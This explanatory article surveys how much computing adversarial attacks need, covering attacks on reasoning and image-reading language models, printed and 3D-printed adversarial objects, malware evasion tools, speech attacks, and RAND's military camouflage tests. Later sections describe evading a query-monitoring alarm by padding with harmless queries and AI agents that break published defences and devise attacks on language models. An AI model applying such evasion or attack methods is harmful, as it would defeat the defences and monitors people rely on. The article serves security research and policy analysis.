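- Altered images still fooled a version of o1 that accepts pictures. McDonald and colleagues put the attack's success rate at 46% at first and 39% with the most reasoning shown. The images came from an attack on Google's Bard, so the attacker had done no work at all on o1.

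McDonald and colleagues suspected that extra reasoning helps only if the model can still follow instructions on an altered input. They attacked three related models that answer questions about pictures, using changes of up to 16 brightness levels to try to make each one produce an insult. They added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture and measured how far the attack was from its goal after 300 gradient steps. The instruction raised this error from 12.4 to 21.1 for the model with the most adversarial training, but made almost no difference for a model with less. The model with no adversarial training produced the insult when the instruction was added. Each figure is the average of only two runs.

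They also tried to make the most robust model call a football a cube. With a warning in the prompt, the attack needed many more steps and succeeded only by making the ball look more like a cube. A person might have hesitated over the altered picture too, so it is debatable whether it still counts as an adversarial input.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller downloadable models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, can also become more robust by reasoning for longer, provided attackers can't see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, perhaps because a longer text has more places where something harmful can appear.

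## Why do physical objects, malware and speech take longer?

Most of the attacks timed so far could change any pixel of a digital file, as long as the change stayed within the limit. Physical objects, malware and speech leave the attacker less freedom. A printed picture must still fool the model when photographed, altered malware must still run, and a doctored recording must make the model output a whole sentence. Many changes that would otherwise fool the model fail these conditions, so finding one that works usually takes more computing.

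### Printed pictures

Kurakin and colleagues tested how well ordinary adversarial pictures survive printing. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, a downloadable Google classifier, and printed them on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page, and used software to crop out each picture. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen pictures.

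The table shows how many of the pictures that fooled the model as digital files no longer did so once printed and photographed.

| Attack | Limit of 4 brightness levels | Limit of 8 | Limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps, any wrong class | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps, least likely class | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

The single-step attack, which takes the least computing, survived printing and photographing best. Kurakin and colleagues think this is because repeated steps find subtler changes, which are more easily destroyed. With a single step and a limit of 16, the model got 36% of the photographed pictures right, compared with 80% for photographs of unaltered pictures.

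A physical attack doesn't always need extra computing. One gradient step may be enough if any wrong class will do and the camera faces the picture. It is much harder to make the model assign an object to one particular class from every angle.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by including the camera's view in the attack. Write *T* for the range of views the camera might have, including different angles, distances and lighting, and *t*(*x* + *δ*) for the picture it takes in view *t*. To get class *y*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that minimises

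expected loss = average over *t* in *T* of *L*ᵧ(*t*(*x* + *δ*))

where *L*ᵧ is the model's error when *y* counts as the correct answer. The full method also penalises changes that people would notice.

There are infinitely many possible views, so each step draws *k* of them at random and averages their gradients:

gradient ≈ (1/*k*) · Σ ∇*L*ᵧ(*t*ᵢ(*x* + *δ*))

Each view needs its own simulated picture, its own forward pass and its own backward pass. Therefore

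work per step ≈ *k* × (simulating one view + one forward pass + one backward pass)

If simulating a view takes little computing, this is about *k* times the work of an ordinary gradient step.

For a solid object, the attacker changes its surface colours. Athalye and colleagues write a simulated view of the object as *Mx* + *b*, where each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours (*x*) plus some background (*b*). The weights in *M* show which parts of the surface appear at each pixel, so the program can use them to convert the gradient for the picture into a gradient for the surface colours.

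They averaged over 40 views per step. Working out *M* and *b* for a new view took a lot of computing, so they kept up to 32 views from the previous step and added at least eight new ones. This saved most of the work of simulating views, but the classifier still had to run on all 40 because the surface colours had changed.

Athalye and colleagues don't report how long this took, but Carlini's estimate of a minute or two for a thousand ordinary steps gives a rough idea. With 40 views, a thousand steps would take 40 to 80 minutes. The researchers tried four settings of the penalty for each combination of object and target class, so each combination would take about three to five hours. Their simulated test covered ten objects with 20 target classes each, which makes 800 searches in total. Run one after another, these would take three to six weeks. The real times were probably much shorter, because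 a GPU can process the 40 views together. The thousand steps are also a guess, and a search that needed only a few hundred would finish sooner.

In simulation, the model gave the chosen class in 83% of views on average. The researchers then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each. The model labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and correctly as a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and correctly as a baseball in ten.

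A wider range of views usually requires a more visible change. If the range is too wide for the perturbation limit, no change within the limit works across the whole range, and more computing won't help.

A faster GPU can't shorten the time spent printing, placing and testing the object, but computing can replace some of this work. Athalye and colleagues' 3D printer reproduced colours inaccurately, and the errors varied from print to print. They added random colour errors to the simulated views instead of reprinting until the colours were right. They contrast their approach with one that uses real photographs of the object, which requires taking and preparing many photographs for every new attack.

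### How much time does realism add?

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed attacks on three kinds of classifier in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to know whether classifiers trained on quick, unrealistic attacks would also resist slow, realistic ones. A realistic attack here is one that produces something that could exist outside the computer model, such as a grammatical sentence or a program that runs.

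| Classifier | Attack | What the attack changes | Average time | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | Letters, which leaves misspellings | 0.15 seconds | 1 |
| Text | PWWS | Words, using synonyms | 0.57 seconds | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler | Words, using synonyms | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | Projected gradient descent | Any measurement | 0.12 seconds | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Measurements, kept consistent | 0.95 seconds | 7.9 |
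| Malware | Projected gradient descent | Any measurement | 0.002 seconds | 1 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | Measurements, within known rules | 36 seconds | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED | The program itself | 45.3 seconds | 22,650 |

The detector looks for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, in measurements of network traffic. These measurements depend on each other. For example, the number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. FENCE uses the gradient to choose one measurement to change, then recalculates the related ones. Because it can still follow the gradient, it takes only about eight times as long as an attack that ignores these dependencies.

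AIMED can't follow a gradient, so it makes altered versions of a malicious program, keeps the most promising ones and combines them into new versions. It also runs each version in a sandbox, an isolated machine, to check that the program still works.

Most of the 22,650-fold difference probably comes from searching without a gradient rather than from keeping the program working. MoEvA2 takes 36 seconds even though it produces only a list of measurements, never a program. The attacks also had different targets. Projected gradient descent attacked a neural network, while AIMED attacked a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no useful gradient. The 0.002-second attack also produced nothing an attacker could use, since none of its lists of measurements obeyed the known rules for real program files.

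Dyrmishi and colleagues also say that AIMED takes one to two minutes per file, but their table lists 45.3 seconds. About 24% of its altered files evaded the original detector. If the times include failed attempts, each success took three to eight minutes on average.

### Programs that must still run

An attack that tests its candidates takes roughly

time per file = number of candidates × (time to edit + time to classify + time to check)

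Checking candidates can easily be the slowest step. *Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack on detectors that monitor what a program does. Each program ran for up to five minutes on one of 35 virtual machines. At five minutes per program, those machines can check 420 programs an hour. An attacker with one machine would need more than eight hours to check 100 programs, and would spend nearly all of that time waiting.

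Many tools avoid this by making only edits that shouldn't affect how the program runs, such as adding unused sections or changing bytes that Windows ignores. The five attacks in *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* work this way, and the researchers also tested the altered files against commercial antivirus products. The last column below is the average time divided by the average evasion rate.

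| Attack | Average time per file | Standard deviation | Average evasion rate | Time per evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-malware | 5.73 seconds | 7.52 seconds | 44.11% | 13 seconds |
| GAMMA section-injection | 118.47 seconds | 69.44 seconds | 10.92% | 18 minutes |
| Partial DOS | 99.27 seconds | 31.13 seconds | 1.21% | 2.3 hours |
| GAMMA padding | 87.61 seconds | 39.28 seconds | 0.68% | 3.6 hours |
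| Full DOS | 169.08 seconds | 104.53 seconds | 1.27% | 3.7 hours |

The two DOS attacks change a part of the file header left over from an older operating system, and Partial DOS can change only 58 bytes of it. Both use gradients, but they weren't faster than the GAMMA attacks, which copy pieces of harmless programs into the file and use only the detector's outputs.

The times depend partly on the settings. The DOS attacks could take up to 50 steps and the GAMMA attacks up to 500 queries, while Gym-malware could make at most ten edits. Gym-malware also attacked a different detector, and its time excludes training on 3,000 malicious files. None of the attacks targeted the commercial products directly, so an attack designed for one of those products might have a very different success rate.

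In the more recent *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five tools on tens of thousands of malicious files. They write that repeatedly editing and classifying files doesn't scale easily, but they give no comparable time per file because other people were using the same server, which made running times unreliable. The tools ran entirely on the server's CPU and didn't use its four A100 GPUs, so GPU-hours would be a poor measure of this kind of attack.

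Košťál and Jureček didn't check whether the altered files still worked, and they warn that such tools sometimes produce faulty files. One tool, Pesidious, returned the same output for different programs in nearly 2,500 cases and an unchanged file in about 500. The researchers replaced these files, but a simple count of files per hour would have included them.

A defender who only needs training examples can avoid these checks. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) generates the lists of numbers a detector uses to represent malware, so there is no program to run.

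Attacks on other models that read program code can take longer than the malware attacks in the table. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) attacks models that judge whether two pieces of compiled code do the same thing. Altering one function, a small section of a program, took an average of 46 to 84 minutes, depending on the model and the version of the attack. For one model, a faster method of choosing which instructions to change reduced the time for that step from 451 seconds to 33, but shortened the whole attack by only about 9%.

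### A whole sentence from a recording

An attack on speech takes longer because of how the model processes the sound and what the attacker wants it to produce, not because recordings contain many numbers. A five-second recording at 16,000 values per second has 80,000 values, about half as many as a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

DeepSpeech, the system that Carlini and Wagner attacked, divides each second of sound into 50 frames and estimates the probability of every character in each frame. It is a recurrent network, which processes frames in order and carries information from one to the next. Each gradient step on a five-second recording therefore has to go through 250 frames and back again, and a GPU can't do all of that work in parallel.

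The attacker also needs the right characters in the right order. The same phrase can fit the frames in many ways, because the system merges repeated characters and ignores blanks. Writing a blank as "–", the six frames "aab––b" and the six frames "ab–bbb" both give "abb". The attack therefore adds up the probabilities of all the valid arrangements:

loss = −log Σ (product of the character probabilities in each frame)

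where the sum runs over every arrangement that gives the target phrase. A standard method calculates this without listing the arrangements one by one.

A single gradient step could make the system transcribe a recording incorrectly, but it couldn't make the system output a chosen phrase. The error fell at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner therefore allowed up to 5,000 steps, which took about an hour on one GTX 1080 Ti. If the search used all 5,000, each step took 0.72 seconds, six to twelve times as long as Carlini's estimate for a step on an image. The attack took an hour because its steps were slower and it needed more of them.

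Some of that hour went into making the change quieter. Once the attack had found a change that produced the phrase, it kept lowering the permitted loudness and searching again until it could find no quieter solution. An attacker who accepts more noise could stop earlier. Making classical music transcribe as speech took 20,000 steps, or about four hours at the same pace.

Later papers sometimes cite the one-hour figure without these details. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives it as the time for one speech example, but doesn't mention the graphics card or the time saved by processing ten recordings together. The measurement is also from 2018. An RTX 5090 has roughly nine times the theoretical 32-bit speed of a 1080 Ti, which would cut the hour to about seven minutes at best. The actual gain would probably be smaller because of the frame-by-frame processing.

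The altered recordings stopped working when someone played them through a speaker and recorded them again. Carlini and Wagner made a recording that survived added digital noise by averaging over random versions of the noise, much as the turtle attack averages over views. This made the change about 10 decibels louder. They don't say how many versions they used. With 40 versions per step, a 5,000-step attack would take 40 hours of computing at the original pace, and a 20,000-step attack on music would take almost a week. Processing the versions together would shorten both times considerably.

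Live speech rules out a long search, because the attacker has heard only what the speaker has already said and must add noise to what comes next. Gong and colleagues train a network to imitate a slower attack, so that one run of the network produces the next piece of noise. If the sound arrives faster than the network can run, each run produces several pieces.

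## Is computing what limits a real attacker?

An attacker who can make an adversarial input in a second still has to get it in front of the target, and may have a simpler way to reach the same goal. Two reports for policymakers give very different impressions of how hard this is.

Lohn wrote in 2020 that attacking a model often takes less expertise than designing one and fewer resources than training one. Anyone can download the tools, and he expected such attacks to become common. He acknowledged that how hard it is to get an attack to the victim and make it cause the intended harm varies from case to case.

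Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), at the policy research organisation RAND, were more sceptical. Their report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because the attacker has to know a great deal about the system, often has no workable way to deliver the attack, and can often use an easier trick instead. Lohn co-wrote this report, so the two reports may be less opposed than they look.

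### Hiding a vehicle or a voice

The RAND researchers imagined US forces using cameras, radar and intercepted radio to search for a valuable enemy asset, and tested how the enemy might hide it from each method.

They first tested how much inside knowledge helps an attacker, using a small CIFAR-10 classifier that normally got 73% of pictures right. A single gradient step cut this to 8% when the attacker had an exact copy of the model. When the attacker had to guess the design and train a surrogate on other data, accuracy still fell to 18%. Missing knowledge therefore made little difference to the result, but the attacker had to collect and label training data. All the data in this test came from CIFAR-10, which is fairly uniform, so a real attacker's surrogate would probably resemble the target less.

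For the camera test, the researchers printed large colourful patterns, called adversarial patches, and attached them to a Jeep. A drone filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet as it drove through high desert. The researchers had full knowledge of the three target detection models, and on digital images the patches cut detection to nearly zero. Outdoors, the patches could still cause errors at a height of about 100 feet, such as making a model detect two objects instead of one. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working.

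More computing wouldn't have solved this problem, because the pattern has to be big enough to show up on camera. Military aircraft may watch from as far as 250 kilometres away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that at that distance a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out hiding anything that moves.

They also calculated that a patch that fooled the detector in 99% of video frames would still fail once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This assumes each frame is an independent trial. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so failures would probably come in clusters, with longer gaps between them.

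The researchers simulated the radar test by adding the reflection of a corner reflector, a cheap metal object about a foot wide, to radar images of military vehicles. The detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100, fell from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score back to 56. A reflector also makes a bright spot on the radar image, so a human analyst would know where to look.

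For speech, they used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which took them about one minute of computing per second of audio. They called this cost "relatively low". They then compared the attack with three crude changes to the recording, using a program that identifies who is speaking:

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 70% |
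| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison is unfair to the adversarial attack, which its inventors designed to change what a transcription program writes down. It succeeded at this every time the altered file reached the program directly. When the researchers sent recordings over a radio, static made both the altered and the unaltered ones impossible to transcribe.

### How far the two reports disagree

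Lohn's claim is mainly about making a model fail, while the RAND study is about hiding something from an army. The study left out decoys, which are meant to make a system detect things that aren't there and waste its operators' time. It also left out attacks on digital files inside the military's own network, because an enemy who had broken in that far could do worse.

Those exclusions matter when applying the results elsewhere. A spammer or a person uploading a forbidden picture doesn't have to deal with a printer, camera or radio, because the website accepts the exact file the attacker made. The Jeep test is therefore weak evidence of how hard such an attack is, as is Lohn's one-second attack on a photograph for how hard it is to hide a truck from an aircraft.

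The reports seem to differ on how easily a defender can recover. Lohn compares weaknesses in machine learning to hardware faults, which are notoriously hard to fix. Zhang and colleagues write that once a defender has found an adversarial input, updating the model against it is often trivial. Both can be right, because retraining on one patch may stop that patch but not the next. An attacker may therefore get only one use out of each design, and repainting a football field takes far more work than repeating a gradient search. But the defender has to notice the attack first, which is difficult when the attack is meant to hide something.

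Both reports recommend protecting the whole system. In Lohn's example, a car whose camera misreads a stop sign might still stop because its laser detects crossing traffic. Zhang and colleagues add that several sensors can fail together. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier movements each time.

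Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than gradient attacks if the attacker can get into the computers that run it. An attacker who can replace the model file doesn't need to search for an adversarial input.

### Do most companies need robust models?

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) takes the sceptical argument further. It claims that most applications don't immediately need a model that resists adversarial inputs, because attacks are rare and robust models cost more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

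They support this with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are adversarial. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model does equally well on attacked and unattacked inputs. If all mistakes are equally costly, the two models break even when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *z*

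which simplifies to *z* = *pA*. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Few robust models come close to that.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes cost the same. If a successful attack costs *r* times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss becomes

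*z* = *rpA* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

In the same example, the company could accept a loss of 8.7 points if attacks cost ten times as much as ordinary mistakes, and 48 points if they cost a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues themselves say the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

They also count the extra computing needed for training, which they say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times that of an ordinary model. This is much higher than the earlier estimate of 11 times for training with a ten-step attack. Training is also done only once, so a million dollars of extra training comes to one cent per input for a company that classifies 100 million inputs.

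The case studies are more persuasive than the formula. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight incidents and demonstrations, and in most of them a measure outside machine learning would have helped. For example, fraudsters in China obtained $77 million by using stolen photographs and faked videos to pass a government face check. Requiring people to register in person would have made this much harder. In other cases the attacker had an easier option. Someone with enough access to alter a medical scan undetected could change the patient's record instead, and a malware author can use standard tools that disguise a program's contents.

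One of the eight cases did require a robust model. The antivirus company Cylance sold a detector that ran on customers' own computers, so anyone could reverse-engineer it. Researchers found text that made the detector classify a file as safe, and they got malware past it by adding this text.

The strongest reply to the argument draws on what Raff and colleagues concede. They accept that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others should already worry about robustness. They also expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial inputs will eventually become the easiest way in. The share of attacks, *p*, can therefore change for the same business, depending on what else the attacker could try, and it can rise quickly once somebody finds and shares an input that works. The small number of known attacks is also weak evidence that they are rare, because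 a successful one usually goes unnoticed.

This reply shows where the argument fails but doesn't make robust models any better. A company that faces few attacks and loses little from each would still be wise to spend its money elsewhere.

### Should a test limit the attacker's computing?

Researchers who test defences also disagree about whether to limit the attacker's computing. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of nine defences from one conference that year, mostly by getting round spoiled gradients. Eykholt and colleagues quote them as saying it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially", for example to fewer than several thousand steps.

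Several thousand steps is a very low limit, since 5,000 steps on ResNet-18 take 18 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. A defence that survives only because the test stopped there has not been shown to protect against an attacker with a gaming graphics card and a few hours.

Security engineers have long used another approach, which is to ask how much work a break takes. They call this the work factor. Manufacturers rate burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools, and nobody expects a safe to hold for ever. It has to hold long enough that the contents aren't worth the trouble or the risk of getting caught. For an adversarial input, an attack is worthwhile if

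chance of success × gain > computing + queries + labour + delivery + expected penalty

Suppose a defence raises the computing time for each picture from 0.36 seconds to one hour on a card that rents for $1.39 per hour. For an attacker with 10,000 spam pictures, the total cost would rise from $1.39 to $13,900. If each picture earns 50 cents, the attacker would take in only $5,000 and lose money. An attacker with one picture worth $1,000 would still go ahead, because the computing would cost only $1.39.

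Unlimited computing is the right assumption for testing a claim that no small change will fool a model, because a single counterexample disproves the claim, however long it took to find. Whether to deploy the model depends on who would attack it and what they would gain, so the work factor is the right measure for that decision.

A defence for a classifier should be tested with no limit on computing before anyone estimates its work factor. The estimate depends on the best attack tried so far, and if the defence spoils gradients, the estimate can fall sharply once somebody corrects the attack program. Cryptographers can trust their estimates more because many people have spent decades trying to break the same few systems. Few defences for classifiers have had that much scrutiny.

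Eykholt and colleagues object that researchers have extended their generous assumptions about an attacker's computing to everything else the attacker needs. Their example is a published attack on a program that looks for staff snooping in hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who somehow has a copy of the detection program and knows most of the hospital's access log. One week of that log has about 82,500 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know about 140 of those entries and would have to find out tens of thousands more. A member of the IT staff could get the log, but could also bypass the detector.

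One can accept this objection and still leave computing unlimited. A defender can't control how long an attacker runs a program at home, so a limit on computing is artificial. It is more realistic to limit queries, because a service can control how many it answers.

Eykholt and colleagues tested how well monitoring a model's queries stops an attack. They ran Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores, against two ResNet-18 classifiers, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Without monitoring, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials on each classifier, after an average of 63 queries on the first and 72 on the second. They then added Blacklight, the alarm for similar queries, and set it to store the last 50. The attack succeeded without setting off the alarm in only 24 trials on the first classifier and 13 on the second.

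An attacker can evade the alarm by sending harmless pictures between rounds of the attack. With a long enough gap, the success rate returned to almost 100%. On the adversarially trained classifier the attack took about 15 rounds, so sending 50 harmless pictures between rounds would add about 700 queries, or about 12 minutes at one query per second. But the attacker has to guess the length of the alarm's memory, and guessing too low may get the account blocked.

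### The price of expert time

Labour can easily be the largest cost in the formula. Carlini needed an hour or two to break the defence he called abnormally easy. At an assumed $100 an hour, that work costs $100 to $200, which would rent an RTX 5090 for three to six days at $1.39 an hour. For an attacker who has to pay an expert, a week of computing is worth paying for if it saves the expert a few hours.

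Public software libraries have already removed much of this work. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lets a user run a standard attack with a single command. The libraries help less against an unfamiliar defence, because the attacker first has to understand it.

In 2021, researchers automated part of that step too. Their program tries combinations of known attacks, settings and ways around spoiled gradients on a small sample of pictures, then keeps the best. The search takes at most 38,400 times the time limit for one attack on one picture, which is 5.3 hours with a half-second limit and 32 hours with a three-second limit. The 32-hour search would cost about $45 on a rented RTX 5090.

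On eight defended models, the attacks the program found left an average of 10.0% of pictures correctly classified, compared with 12.9% for AutoAttack. The gain was much larger on some models, including one where the figure fell from 22.3% to 12.1%. But the program can only combine methods that people have already built into it, so a person would still be needed to break a defence that requires a new idea.

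Language models can now do some of this work as well. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether they could break published defences without help. The researchers compared defences written as exercises, where the code is tidy, with the original research code:

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' main agent | 75% | 13% |
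| A stronger language model | 54% | 21% |

The gap suggests that much of the human work is understanding messy code. An attacker often has to do this before calculating any gradients, and a faster GPU doesn't help. These results date from March 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably break more of the real defences.

By March 2026, agents could also improve the attacks themselves. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, although the agents did significantly worse without access to the earlier methods.

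An automated attack that outperforms other algorithms may still do worse than a person. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms that need little computing break image classifiers' defences far more effectively than any human could by hand. For language models, however, human experts still did better than automated attacks in late 2025, as Rando and colleagues had also found.
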